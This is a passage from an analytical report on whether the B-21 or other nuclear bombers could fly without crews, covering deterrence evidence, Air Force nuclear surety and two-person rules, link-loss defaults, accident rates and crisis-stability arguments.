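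Earlier research was more favourable to some short deployments, particularly large ones and those made during a crisis. The experts Martini and colleagues consulted thought the size and complexity of an exercise mattered more than its frequency. They saw short deployments as proof of capability, but thought forces permanently stationed abroad showed commitment better. These views weaken the case that uncrewed bombers could strengthen deterrence by flying more often.

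Nuclear weapons do not seem to help much with compellence. *Standoffs*, a book chapter covering more than 200 explicit compellent threats, found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others. Its explanation is that carrying out a nuclear threat would have such serious consequences for the state making it that few people believe the threat unless that state's survival is at risk. Compellence differs from defending oneself or an ally, so the finding is more relevant to attempts to coerce Iran than to flights to protect South Korea.

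All such studies face a selection problem, because governments tend to send bombers when a crisis is already bad. Suppose 80 of 100 disputes are mild and 20 are severe, and without bombers 10 per cent of the mild ones and 60 per cent of the severe ones would turn violent. A government sends bombers only to the severe disputes, which cuts the rate of violence there to 45 per cent, so nine turn violent instead of twelve. But an analyst who compared the two groups would find violence in 45 per cent of disputes with bombers and 10 per cent of those without, and might conclude that bombers cause violence.

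These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is well established. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, used a game-theoretic model to show how selection effects arise in crisis data. Leaders consider the other side's likely response before they start a dispute, so the disputes that occur are not a random sample. Selection can also make bombers look more effective than they are, if governments send them mostly where they expect the opponent to give way. In Post's data, hesitant governments may have chosen air power because it committed them to less, and their threats might have failed whatever forces they sent.

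This problem should be smaller for routine flights scheduled months ahead, so RAND's disappointing result for bomber task forces is harder to dismiss. But RAND's *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition* found that Russia often reacted to American moves after considerable delays and in other places, so a study that looks for a response soon after each flight could miss both the benefits and the harm.

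There is less statistical evidence on reassurance. Bussiere described an "unyielding" demand for bombers, and allies regularly send fighters to fly with them, which suggests that allied governments value the visits. This evidence does not show that the visits make those governments more confident of American protection. The RAND analysis of bomber sorties measured deterrence but did not cover allied opinion.

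### The argument over the visible leg

Defenders of nuclear bombers rely heavily on the argument that bombers are visible. Blackwell, an Air Force adviser, and Costanzo, a professor at one of its colleges, argue that an American force made up only of submarines could not demonstrate intent to regional adversaries or to allies. They write that submarines "simply could not do what the B-2 bombers did over Korea in 2013". They make a good case that bombers are easier to display than submarines, but offer little evidence that these displays change what adversaries do.

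Watson (2017), in *Rethinking the US Nuclear Triad*, accepts that bombers are the best leg of the triad for signalling and doubts that this will change, but argues that the United States now has less need to signal. In Europe during the Cold War, it could reassure a whole alliance by basing nuclear weapons there. In Asia, it had separate agreements with each ally and had to demonstrate its commitment more often. Bombers became almost the only way to do so after President George H. W. Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from the region. Watson argues that nuclear crises between states have since become rarer, and that countries such as North Korea and Iran have shown that they will ignore attempts to deter their nuclear programmes. He concludes that "outdated arguments and perspectives" sustain the commitment to nuclear bombers.

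He also objects to the cost, citing an estimate of $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion a year for the bomber leg between 2014 and 2018, against about $2.9 billion for the submarines and less than $2 billion for the ICBMs. Those figures make his case look stronger than it is, since he wants to keep the bombers for conventional war.

Watson's claim that rivalry between states was giving way to terrorism and cyberattacks has not held up. Solen (2025), in *The Truth about the Sino-Russian Combined Patrols*, counts nine joint patrols by Chinese and Russian military aircraft since 2019 and calls the one in November 2024 a clear nuclear threat. After a later joint patrol, two B-52s flew with Japanese fighters over the Sea of Japan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-52s, Japanese Fighters Fly Together After China and Russia Fly Bomber Patrol*. Governments evidently still want to send signals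 with bombers. Watson's doubt about whether such signals work is harder to rebut, and the RAND results partly support it.

James Hasik and Rachel Rizzo, in the Atlantic Council's *Does the Long-Range Strike Bomber need nuclear capability*, are also unsure how seriously other countries take bomber deployments, and they call signalling with nuclear-armed bombers "a bit buccaneering". They quote General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, who said nobody had shown him anything that required a person in the new bomber. Cartwright remarked that the country trusts ballistic missiles with nuclear weapons even though they have no crews either. The comparison with missiles is poor for signalling, because a Minuteman cannot fly past North Korea and return. But an uncrewed B-21 could, and in their case for visible bombers, the defenders give no reason why it would need a pilot.

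## Nuclear safety rules applied to an aircraft without a crew

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) requires at least two qualified crew members to be in the aircraft whenever it taxis with nuclear weapons aboard. An uncrewed bomber carrying nuclear weapons could not taxi to the runway without breaking this rule, which is the clearest official reason to keep a crew aboard.

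Nobody appears to have written nuclear safety rules with uncrewed bombers in mind. The bomber rules do not mention them, and neither does the chapter on combat aircraft in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023). The closest official text is still the 2014 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, which warns about missing safeguards but is only guidance. The bomber rules cover only the B-2 and the B-52, so the Air Force needs new or amended rules for the B-21 whether or not that aircraft ever flies nuclear missions without a crew.

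### Four standards and two people

The Pentagon bases its rules on four surety standards, set out in *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The first calls for measures to stop a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion in an accident or after a crew jettisons it. The second is meant to stop people from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a proper order, and the third is meant to stop a fault or mistake from causing any of these. The fourth covers unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or use of a weapon.

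The reference to digital access was added in December 2024. The previous version of the fourth standard required only adequate security. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, presented the revision as a way to manage surety and cybersecurity risks together. The change takes effect only as each military service revises its own rules. The new wording matters more for an uncrewed bomber than for a crewed one, because an uncrewed bomber has to accept commands from outside the aircraft.

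The Air Force's main protection against a disloyal or careless insider is the two-person rule, which it calls the two-person concept. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from having the chance to do something wrong or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. Both team members must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong act promptly, and must step in at once to stop it. Both must also be certified under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens people who will work with nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon requires continuous evaluation of their reliability afterwards. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team.

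An uncrewed aircraft satisfies this rule in one respect, because nobody is near the weapon in flight and so no lone individual can tamper with it by hand. But the bomber rules also require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception, and an uncrewed aircraft does not meet that requirement.

Removing the crew would also move the opportunity for a wrong act to the ground, where operators control the aircraft and engineers write its software. Both groups would need to be screened and work in two-person teams. The Air Force could build on its existing manual for nuclear software, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020).

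The Air Force already lets one person fly with a nuclear weapon in some cases. It bars pilots with interim certification from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may fly them alone. Its design criteria also allow one person to use a multi-crew aircraft in combat, provided that the necessary bypass is done before take-off and cannot be done in flight. A supporter of uncrewed bombers could fairly argue that the two-person rule is not absolute. But a lone pilot has passed the screening and can act on a warning light, and neither exception covers an aircraft with nobody in it.

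### Coded locks and consent to release

Several steps must happen before a bomber's weapon can explode. The weapon first needs authorisation, usually through a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code, which commanders send through the chain of command. Prearming then sets the weapon so that releasing it starts the sequence leading to a nuclear explosion. A mechanical lock on the rack must open before the weapon can drop, and the weapon arms itself only after it has fully separated from the aircraft.

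The crew control the middle of this sequence through what the U.S. Air Force calls nuclear consent, a deliberate act that gives two people control over unlocking the rack and prearming the weapon. In an aircraft with several crew members, two of them must independently operate separate controls. On the B-2, the pilot and the mission commander each have a panel with one switch for unlocking and another for prearming. The switches stay off under covers closed with safety wire and a seal, and a broken seal is evidence of tampering. If the crew withdraw their consent, the rack locks again.

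The design criteria limit the probability of accidental prearming and release. Over an aircraft's lifetime, the chance that faults will send a prearming signal must be less than one in a million. The same limit applies to accidental release from each weapon position while the rack is locked. Once the rack is unlocked, the limit is one in a thousand for each unlocking.

These limits on failure rates apply to faults in normal conditions. They are a poor guide to the risk of hacking, because an intruder in the software, unlike a random fault, could time a wrong command to do the most harm. For deliberate acts, the criteria have a different rule, which says that no two independent errors or unauthorised acts may be enough to prearm or release a weapon before authorised nuclear operations begin. That rule would be hard to meet on an uncrewed aircraft if both operators' consents passed through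 the same computer, because one intrusion could forge both.

The criteria repeatedly require "human intent" without requiring the human to be aboard, although they assign the consent controls to aircrew. Two people with separate controls in a ground station could arguably fulfil the purpose of these rules. A fully autonomous bomber would have more trouble doing so. In modern weapons, the equipment that generates the prearming signal must not have access to the information it needs to do so until the moment of use. A crew can supply that information in flight. Without a crew, it would have to arrive by radio or come from onboard storage that the equipment could not access earlier.

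### One mission, from loading to landing

If the Air Force sent an uncrewed B-21 on a nuclear patrol lasting several days, ground teams could still load it as they load bombers now, working in pairs, fueling the aircraft first, keeping conventional weapons off it, and checking electronically afterwards that the nuclear weapons are safe. They would also have to establish that the remote controls worked. The rules forbid using the loaded weapons to troubleshoot the controls, so engineers would have to test the system with dummy weapons beforehand. Without a flight crew to make its own inspection, there would be one less chance to catch an error, although that inspection failed to catch the one at Minot in 2007.

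The present rules on human presence are strictest when the aircraft is being moved. Two qualified crew members must start the engines, two people must sit in the cockpit during towing, and two crew members must be aboard during taxiing. Because the B-21 has a cockpit, two people could ride in it to the runway and then climb out. That would satisfy the taxi rule but delay take-off in an emergency, when a bomber may have only minutes to escape. Alternatively, a new rule could let operators steer the aircraft remotely. The danger then would be a lost link or a brake failure while a loaded aircraft is moving past other loaded aircraft, with nobody in the cockpit to shut down the engines.

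On patrol, the crew keep the weapons in a safe configuration until they receive permission to prepare them. The aircraft must warn the crew if a rack unlocks or a weapon prearms without a command, or if the system cannot determine whether a weapon is safe. If the crew expect to lose the aircraft, they make the weapons safe. If they have time and the aircraft is equipped for it, they also lock the weapons and use "command disable", which puts critical parts out of action without an explosion.

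An uncrewed bomber would have to send its warnings to operators on the ground and make the weapons safe by itself if nobody answered. Its software would need to recognise a coming crash early enough to complete the last protective steps before the weapons hit the ground. If the software reacted too readily, a faulty sensor could disable working weapons during a crisis.

A long uncrewed patrol would also involve more people than a crewed flight. Horowitz and colleagues note that uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80 hours. With two operators on duty at a time and eight-hour shifts, such a flight would require 20 individual shifts, while a crewed B-21 has the same two people aboard throughout. Rested operators would probably make fewer mistakes than a pilot on the second day of a mission. But someone could misreport a fault at each shift change, and the Air Force would have to screen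 more people for access to the controls.

Crews may depart from many safety rules in an emergency, but they must always have a valid, authenticated order before they use a weapon. On an uncrewed mission, operators could check the order and pass it on, or the aircraft could check the code itself. Passing it on would add a communications link and a building that the enemy could destroy, so a genuine order might reach the operators but not the bomber. If the aircraft checked the code itself, the order could get through without the building, but compromised software might accept a false one.

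Under the consent rules, an aircraft carrying several nuclear weapons normally needs a fresh act of human intent for each target at the moment of release. But consent given after the aircraft has reached a control point may stay in force from then on. Two remote operators could conceivably give consent as the bomber crossed that point, and it could then attack without further contact. It is unclear whether the Air Force would read the rule that way, since it wrote the rule for a crew who would still be aboard to withdraw their consent. If the aircraft instead needed continuous consent by radio, jamming would cut off that consent and the weapons rack would lock.

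A bomber may return with some or all of its weapons. On aircraft that have cockpit controls for the permissive action link, the crew relock the weapons as soon as practical after a recall, after turning back without an order, or after attacking only some of their targets. An uncrewed aircraft would have to relock them by itself and confirm that it had. Without that confirmation, the ground team would have to approach an aircraft whose weapons might still be unlocked. A trained team could be waiting at its home base, but if a fault forced the aircraft to land elsewhere, the weapons would have no American custodian until a team arrived.

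The Air Force could change all these requirements without an act of Congress. It has set procedures for amending safety rules, and an under secretary of defence approves the result. A design that does not meet one of the criteria can still get approval for a deviation. The Air Force then assesses the risk under the alternative safeguards, and that risk must be no worse than "high" on a scale whose higher levels are "very high", "extreme" and "existential". So the rules do not permanently forbid an uncrewed nuclear bomber, but someone would have to show in detail how it could be as safe as they require.

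### The comparison with missile silos

The Air Force already applies the two-person rule remotely in its missile force, whose launch crews work away from the silos. The design criteria prevent any single operator from sending the authorisation or launch command. Until an order arrives, the launch system must not contain enough information to produce a launch. Each missile is monitored from at least two locations, and if the system detects an unsafe condition, it must automatically try to make the weapon safe and cut its power. The probability of an accidental launch through the normal launch sequence must be less than one in a trillion over each missile's lifetime.

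This is good evidence that two people can control a nuclear weapon without sitting beside it. The storage rules support the same conclusion, because they allow certain critical parts of nuclear weapon systems to stay in an unattended vault, provided that nobody can open the locks alone and that alarms report to a staffed post. A thief would arguably find a bomber at 12,000 metres harder to reach than a vault.

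The comparison with a silo-based missile is weaker when something fails. Buried cables connect the missile to its launch crew, and if contact is lost, the missile stays where it is. Guards can drive out to it and technicians can take their time. An aircraft that loses contact has to keep flying on limited fuel, so someone must have decided in advance where it will go.

The Air Force's airborne launch control system lets a crew in an aircraft launch Minuteman missiles by radio, so defenders of uncrewed bombers can argue that the service already trusts a radio link with a nuclear launch command. But that link is a backup for sending one command to a missile in a known place. An uncrewed bomber's link would have to work for days over a great distance, and some of its most important messages would be orders not to attack.

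### When the link fails

The central difficulty is that an uncrewed bomber can be recalled only over a communications link, which an enemy can jam or attack. Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*, which draws on an interview with Paul Scharre, describes the hardest case as a nuclear drone in a holding pattern during a crisis. The people in charge would need reliable communications and very trustworthy onboard software to be sure they still controlled its weapons.

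A crewed bomber needs a radio link for recall too, but its crew need it only for orders, which can be short coded messages. An uncrewed aircraft might also depend on the link for consent, fault reports and help with landing. A short message is easier to get through jamming than a continuous exchange, and every transmission from a stealth bomber could help an enemy find it.

Designers would have to choose in advance what the aircraft does when the link fails. The table sets out four possible defaults.

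| Default after link loss | What it protects | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Prevents an attack that leaders can no longer stop | An enemy could turn back a justified retaliation by jamming |
| Wait in a holding pattern | Gives operators time to restore contact | The aircraft could run out of fuel, or an enemy could find it |
| Continue to the target | Lets retaliation go ahead despite jamming | The aircraft could carry out an attack that leaders have cancelled |
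| Disable the weapons | Prevents anyone from using them | A fault or jamming could disarm the bomber when it is needed |

The best choice changes during the mission. Before any attack order, returning is the safest default, and Cold War crews did the same under positive control. Waiting for a limited time first would keep a brief radio fault from ending the patrol. Disabling the weapons at this stage would protect them if the aircraft later crashed or came down in hostile territory, but it would also let an enemy put bombers out of action with a jammer. The aircraft would have to disable them automatically, because it could not receive the command over a broken link.

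If an aircraft loses contact with its commanders after receiving a valid order, no default is clearly safe. A government that mainly fears a mistaken attack would program the aircraft to turn back, and one that mainly fears losing its ability to retaliate would program it to continue. Commanders face the same choice when they write standing orders for a crew. But a crew can try another radio, look for signs of jamming, and later report what happened. This advantage is limited, because a crew that is cut off knows no better than a computer whether leaders have changed their minds.

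Besides jamming, the link is vulnerable to spoofing and hacking. In spoofing, an attacker sends false signals that the aircraft accepts as real, such as a false satellite position. In hacking, an intruder gets into the software itself, perhaps through a supplier long before take-off. The safest default is for the bomber to return home when it loses contact, but spoofing can defeat this by corrupting its navigation. Gyroscopes and star sightings, which guide ballistic missiles, do not depend on satellite signals and would make spoofing harder. Neither they nor the absence of a radio would protect against malicious software already aboard.

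Jill Hruby of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, judged that autonomous systems had trouble planning routes without satellite navigation and defending themselves against cyberattack. She proposed banning fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. Her proposal leaves open whether to ban a remotely piloted bomber, which people would supervise for most of its flight. But that bomber would become fully autonomous whenever its link failed, and would then face both problems.

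### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

The best-known loss of a military drone to another state came in December 2011, when Iran obtained an American RQ-170 and displayed it, apparently almost intact. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Popular Science wrote that Iran had probably jammed the drone's communications and fed it false coordinates, but offered no technical evidence. Neither government has published the data that would settle the dispute.

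Either a state with far less money than the United States defeated the controls of one of America's most secret aircraft, as Iran claims, or the aircraft failed without enemy help and its automatic routines did not bring it home, as the American account holds. Both outcomes would be intolerable with nuclear weapons aboard, so the case is a fair warning even though its cause is unknown. It is much weaker evidence about how likely such a loss would be on a B-21, because the designers have had more than a decade to study the case and the bomber's nuclear systems would have to meet stricter criteria.

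If the RQ-170 that Iran captured had carried a nuclear bomb, a coded lock called a permissive action link would have made the bomb very difficult for Iran to detonate. The lock would not have stopped Iran from keeping the weapon, examining it or removing the nuclear material. Command disable might have ruined some of the components if someone had sent the command in time.

### How many aircraft a standing patrol would lose

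Aircraft would crash even with perfect links. Twelve bombers in the air all year would fly 105,120 hours (12 × 365 × 24). At two losses per 100,000 flying hours, the force would lose an average of about 2.1 aircraft a year. If crashes were independent of one another, only about one year in eight would pass without any.

Two losses per 100,000 hours is only an illustration, so the table repeats the calculation with published rates. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives the Air Force's figures for "Class A" mishaps, the most serious category, which includes deaths and very expensive damage as well as destroyed aircraft. In fiscal year 2023 the rate was 1.18 per 100,000 hours for crewed aircraft and 2.91 for uncrewed ones. The service lost ten aircraft outright, a rate of 0.58 per 100,000 hours. The table also includes a rough estimate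 from the crashes on SAC's airborne alert in the 1960s.

| Rate used | Events per 100,000 hours | Events per year, twelve aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative losses | 2 | 2.1 |
| Crashes on airborne alert, 1961–68 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Air Force aircraft destroyed, 2023 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| Class A mishaps, crewed, 2023 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| Class A mishaps, uncrewed, 2023 | 2.91 | 3.1 |

The uncrewed rate is about two and a half times the crewed one. If the same ratio held for destroyed aircraft, an uncrewed patrol would lose about 1.5 bombers a year, compared with 0.6 for a crewed one. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the 2023 rates are averages over whole fleets, and most Air Force drones are much cheaper than a B-21 and have fewer backup systems. A bomber designed to carry people should be sturdier, even when it flies without them. The rates also vary from year to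 year. The uncrewed rate was 3.58 in 2016, and the Air Force lost 14 aircraft in 2020 but six in 2022.

However, none of these figures includes losses to enemy action, and peacetime drones seldom refuel in the air, which a bomber on a long patrol would have to do. A loss rate of 0.6 to two aircraft a year seems a reasonable guess for planning. Even the lower rate would mean losing about six bombers in a decade, each carrying several nuclear weapons.

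A nuclear explosion would still be very unlikely. The design criteria limit the chance of one to less than one in a million for each weapon in a crash or similar accident. If two bombers carrying eight weapons each crashed every year, the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion would be below about one in 60,000, provided the weapons met the requirement. Scattered plutonium and missing weapons would be far more common, as they were in the 1960s, and some of the wreckage might land in a country that wanted to keep it.

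## Theoretical arguments about stability, for and against

A standing patrol of uncrewed nuclear bombers would probably lose an aircraft every year or two. Its supporters therefore have to show that it would reduce the risk of nuclear war enough to justify the crashes. No state is publicly known to have flown such a patrol, so both sides argue from theory. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about aircraft, data links and how leaders behave in a crisis, and some of those assumptions are easy to check.

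### The case for an uncrewed nuclear bomber

In *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), Adam Lowther, a research professor at an Air Force institute, proposed that the Air Force replace its nuclear bombers with a drone that would carry only nuclear weapons. The drone would be developed from the X-47B, an experimental Navy-funded jet drone. Each would carry two B61 bombs and cost $150 million, while he expected the crewed bomber that the Air Force was then planning to cost about $1 billion.

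Lowther expected the drone to survive because it would be small and stealthy. It would be less than half the size of a B-52 and need a much shorter runway, so in a crisis the Air Force could spread its drones over more airfields. Commanders could recall the drone, redirect it if its target moved, or have it circle until they found the target again. It could also fly through fallout that would make a pilot ill. He gave no figure for how long it could stay in the air, although later writers treated endurance as the main attraction.

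His price comparison is less favourable than it looks. Each drone would carry two bombs, at a cost of $75 million per bomb. A $1 billion bomber would cost less per bomb if it carried 14 or more, and some heavy bombers can carry 20. The drones' real advantage is that $1 billion would buy six of them, so an enemy would have more aircraft to find. But nobody built the drone, and early cost estimates for military aircraft are often too low.

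Lowther answered four objections. Two of them, that President Obama wanted a smaller arsenal and that many Americans saw terrorism as the gravest threat, belonged to the politics of 2009. The other two are still current. Critics said that a drone could not adapt to events its programmers had not foreseen, and that a crew brings accountability and moral certainty. Lowther accepted that these concerns had some merit but thought the benefits were greater. His answer on adaptability was only a prediction that the technology would improve. He also noted that airmen would still take part from the ground, which is a fair answer on accountability, since an officer at a ground station can be just as responsible for releasing a bomb.

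Cornett (2014), in *Unmanned Bomber*, argued for flying the future B-21 without a crew on nuclear missions. John Cornett, a B-52 electronic warfare officer, wrote it as his master's thesis at an Air Force college, so it has no official standing. He argued that other nuclear states were modernising their forces while arms treaties held back only the United States and Russia, and that an uncrewed option would help the United States keep its lead. Crew fatigue would no longer limit a mission, and commanders could still recall the aircraft, unlike a missile. He suggested adding 40 of the new bombers to the 60 nuclear bombers then planned.

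Cornett assumed that the two-person rule would still apply. Two airmen would control the bomber through satellites at all times, with procedures for handing over control. He acknowledged that enemies could jam existing drones and asked how the new bomber would cope, but did not answer. His evidence that drones were ready was their success in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they flew mostly against insurgents.

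In a chapter for Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, the air power specialist Justin Bronk explained why that success is a poor guide. He expected satellite links to be extremely unreliable in a war between advanced powers, and concluded that combat drones would be worth buying only if they could find and attack targets without real-time human control. If he is right, Cornett's two airmen would lose contact with the bomber when they most needed it. It is hard to see how the advocates could keep both their promise that people will always control the aircraft and their promise that it will work in a nuclear war.

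Bronk also made a stronger argument about efficiency than either advocate. Crewed air forces spend much of their aircraft's flying life on training. In his example, Britain had about 145 Typhoon fighters, but only around 55 were generally available for front-line use, partly because new pilots had to train on some of the others. A drone fleet would need far fewer training flights, so more of its aircraft could be ready for operations. The saving is limited, however, because ground crews and controllers need practice too, as the Navy found with its DASH helicopters.

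### How many aircraft longer flights keep in the air

The protection that endurance gives a bomber force depends on the share of the fleet it keeps in the air. That share is S ÷ (S + T), where S is the length of a flight and T is the time on the ground between flights. If 20 bombers each need 40 hours on the ground between flights, about 7 are in the air at any moment when flights last 20 hours, and about 13 when flights last 80 hours.

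This calculation favors the drone by assuming the same 40 hours on the ground after a flight four times as long. Engines and other parts wear with use, so an aircraft that has flown for 80 hours will generally need more work. The table shows how many of the 20 bombers would be in the air under three illustrative assumptions about ground time.

| Time on the ground | 20-hour flights | 40-hour flights | 80-hour flights |
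|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours after any flight | 6.7 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 20 hours, plus one hour per hour flown | 6.7 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Two hours per hour flown | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because loading and inspection take about the same time after any flight, while repairs increase with use. On that assumption, quadrupling the length of a flight adds only two aircraft to the patrol, and the drone adds only one compared with crews who fly for 40 hours. B-2 crews have flown that long, but an air force would need a great many crews to do it every week.

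Drones do better if the bombers have to wait in a particular place. If the patrol area is five hours from base, a 20-hour crewed flight leaves 10 hours there and an 80-hour drone flight leaves 70. With the middle row's ground times, about 3 of the 20 bombers would be in the area if they were crewed and about 8 if they were drones. Bombers do not need to wait in a distant area just to survive, since a bomber circling near its own base is also off the ground.

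Keeping 13 of 20 aircraft in the air all year would require each to fly about 5,800 hours, roughly 16 times what American bombers averaged in 1958 and more than a typical airliner flies. Crashes would also increase. At the Air Force's 2023 loss rate, a patrol of 7 aircraft would lose one about every three years, and a patrol of 13 would lose one about every eighteen months.

The bombers would also depend on tankers, which an enemy could attack on their runways. In 1959, Strategic Air Command used ten tankers to keep five B-52s aloft. An attack that destroyed the tankers would leave the bombers with only the fuel on board, and leaders would have hours rather than days to decide whether to use them.

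Horowitz and colleagues gave endurance figures of 40 hours for the longest B-2 mission, 80 hours for an uncrewed flight and 64 days for the record by an aircraft that can be refuelled. The B-2 figure was too low when published, since one crew had flown for 44 hours early in the Afghan war. The Orion, a propeller-driven drone, made the 80-hour flight. The 64-day record belongs to a Cessna 172, a light aircraft that flew in 1958 with people aboard, so it does little to support the case for removing crews.

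More recent endurance records are longer but no more relevant. Boulanin cited a 26-day flight in 2018 by the Zephyr, a solar-powered Airbus drone, and Zephyrs have since stayed up for more than 60 days, but a Zephyr weighs less than a nuclear bomb. The closest recent comparison is the 37-hour flight that crewed B-2s made to Iran and back in June 2025. Horowitz and colleagues expected that a drone able to refuel in flight would stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine oil or something broke. That is plausible for a large stealthy jet, but no such aircraft is publicly known to have done it.

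### What an airborne force would do to a crisis

Horowitz and colleagues suggested that longer patrols could reduce a government's fear of losing its nuclear forces in a first strike. Boulanin agreed, but thought the benefit came mainly from the physical qualities of uncrewed vehicles and less from their autonomy.

Bombers on the ground are vulnerable. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid small attack drones in trucks near several Russian air bases, one of them close to the Chinese border, and used Russia's mobile phone network to launch them. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports Ukrainian assessments that this attack, Operation Spider's Web, destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. The attack also weakens Lowther's argument for dispersal, since it reached several distant bases at once. But shelters and better guards would protect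 bombers from small drones at much less risk than a permanent nuclear patrol.

Kent and colleagues' comparison for measuring first-strike stability shows when an airborne force would matter most. Suppose that a state's only nuclear weapons are on its 20 bombers, that a surprise attack would destroy all those on the ground, and that retaliation does damage in proportion to the number left. With 7 bombers in the air, an attacker would suffer about a third of the damage the full force could do. The attacker's leaders would be tempted to strike first whenever they thought the chance of being attacked was above one in three. With 13 in the air, that threshold would rise to two in three.

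That result depends heavily on the assumption that the state has only bombers. The United States also has missile submarines at sea, which could deliver a devastating retaliation even if its airfields were destroyed, so six more bombers in the air would hardly change a rival's calculation. The argument is much stronger for a state without secure submarines, and such a state may also be more willing to accept the risks.

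Long patrols could also frighten the other side. Horowitz and colleagues noted that a drone could wait near its targets for longer than a crewed bomber and so strike promptly. The same patrol would give the adversary less warning of an attack. The adversary would then gain less from striking first but would also see more danger in waiting, and the theory does not establish which effect would be larger. Bronk worried that capable combat drones would put more "use or lose" pressure on nuclear states that rely on ground-based air defences, among which he counted Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan.

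Crewed B-21s could have the same effect during shorter patrols. A government that only wanted its bombers to survive could keep them over its own territory or far out at sea. Advocates also value the bombers' ability to threaten an adversary, and the government would give up some of that ability by keeping them there.

### Armed patrols with nobody aboard

Alexander Velez-Green rejected uncrewed nuclear bombers in *The nuclear mission must stay manned*, a 2016 commentary from CNAS, a Washington research institute. He accepted that armed forces should automate many other things. In 2019 he developed the argument with Horowitz and Scharre.

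The three of them wrote that leaders who sent uncrewed bombers on patrol would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to communications links and onboard automation. That would be literally true only if the aircraft could arm and release its weapons without a valid order. A coded lock prevents this unless somebody obtains the code or defeats the lock. Leaders would instead be delegating the task of keeping the weapons safe until an order arrives.

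That task is still important, and a crew now does part of it. For example, people aboard can cut the power to a malfunctioning computer. But their presence is an imperfect safeguard. In 2007, a crew flew from Minot without knowing that they had nuclear weapons aboard. The objection hardly applies to cruise missiles, which fly alone only after a crew has launched them to attack.

Horowitz and colleagues also warned of accidental escalation, in which a state unintentionally takes a threatening step because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control of its forces. An uncrewed bomber straying over a border after a navigation fault would be an example. They distinguished accidental escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not realise that it has crossed an adversary's red line. A state might, for example, fly a patrol that it considers routine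 but its neighbour considers an attack.

An accident could start a war only if the owner lost control of the aircraft, the aircraft then did something that looked hostile, the adversary noticed and believed it was deliberate, and the adversary responded with force before the owner could explain. If a patrol lost control of one aircraft a year, one loss in ten looked hostile, and the adversary responded with force to one in twenty of those, an armed response would occur about once every 200 years. These numbers are invented, and the one-in-twenty figure could be far higher in a severe crisis, when a government would most want its bombers in the air.

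Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war, and they noted that past accidents had raised tensions without causing escalation, which is somewhat reassuring. The same chain of events could also begin with a crewed bomber, as it might have at Thule in 1968. The main difference is that a crew who are lost or whose aircraft has a fault can radio for help, turn away or show that they mean no harm, while an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can do so only if somebody programmed it to recognise the problem.

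One of their examples shows how useful a crew can be. In 2007 a software fault struck eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line, disabling their navigation, some communications and part of their fuel systems. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii. All eight aircraft had the same fault at the same moment, which is worrying for a fleet of drones running identical software. The endurance calculation treats 13 bombers in the air as 13 separate chances to survive, but one programming error could disable them all.

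### A third party at the controls

Horowitz and colleagues described "catalytic escalation," in which a third party hacks one state's weapons and uses them against another, so that the two states fight each other. They considered it less likely than an accident but among the worst cases.

To fire a bomber's nuclear weapon, an intruder would have to get into the aircraft's systems, stay hidden, defeat the coded locks and forge the operators' consent. The state that was hit would then have to blame the aircraft's owner and remain unconvinced by the owner's denials. It would be easier to fly the bomber into another state's airspace during a crisis, which would require no nuclear codes and might still provoke a response.

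Experts disagree about how hard it would be to break into nuclear command systems. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate an adversary's systems, but the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, in another chapter of Boulanin's collection, were more worried. They argued that no computer system is perfectly secure and that good security only makes an attack require too many resources to be practical. Machine learning could reduce the resources needed. Yet they admitted that a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch is not always easy to trace.

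A bomber's onboard controls give hackers a more direct route than the peripheral systems that Avin and Amadae had in mind. On a crewed bomber, hackers would also have to deceive or lock out two people with their own instruments and switches, which is a real obstacle, although false data on a cockpit display could mislead the crew. Hackers could tamper with a cruise missile before launch, but they would have to wait for someone to fire it, and its flight lasts only a few hours. An uncrewed bomber on patrol would give them several days with nobody aboard to interfere. The takeover argument is therefore stronger against uncrewed bombers than against crewed bombers or cruise missiles, even though a takeover would require an unlikely series of events.

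### Telling a nuclear patrol from a conventional one

A B-21 can carry nuclear or conventional weapons internally, so an adversary watching one fly past could not tell which it was carrying, whether or not a crew was aboard.

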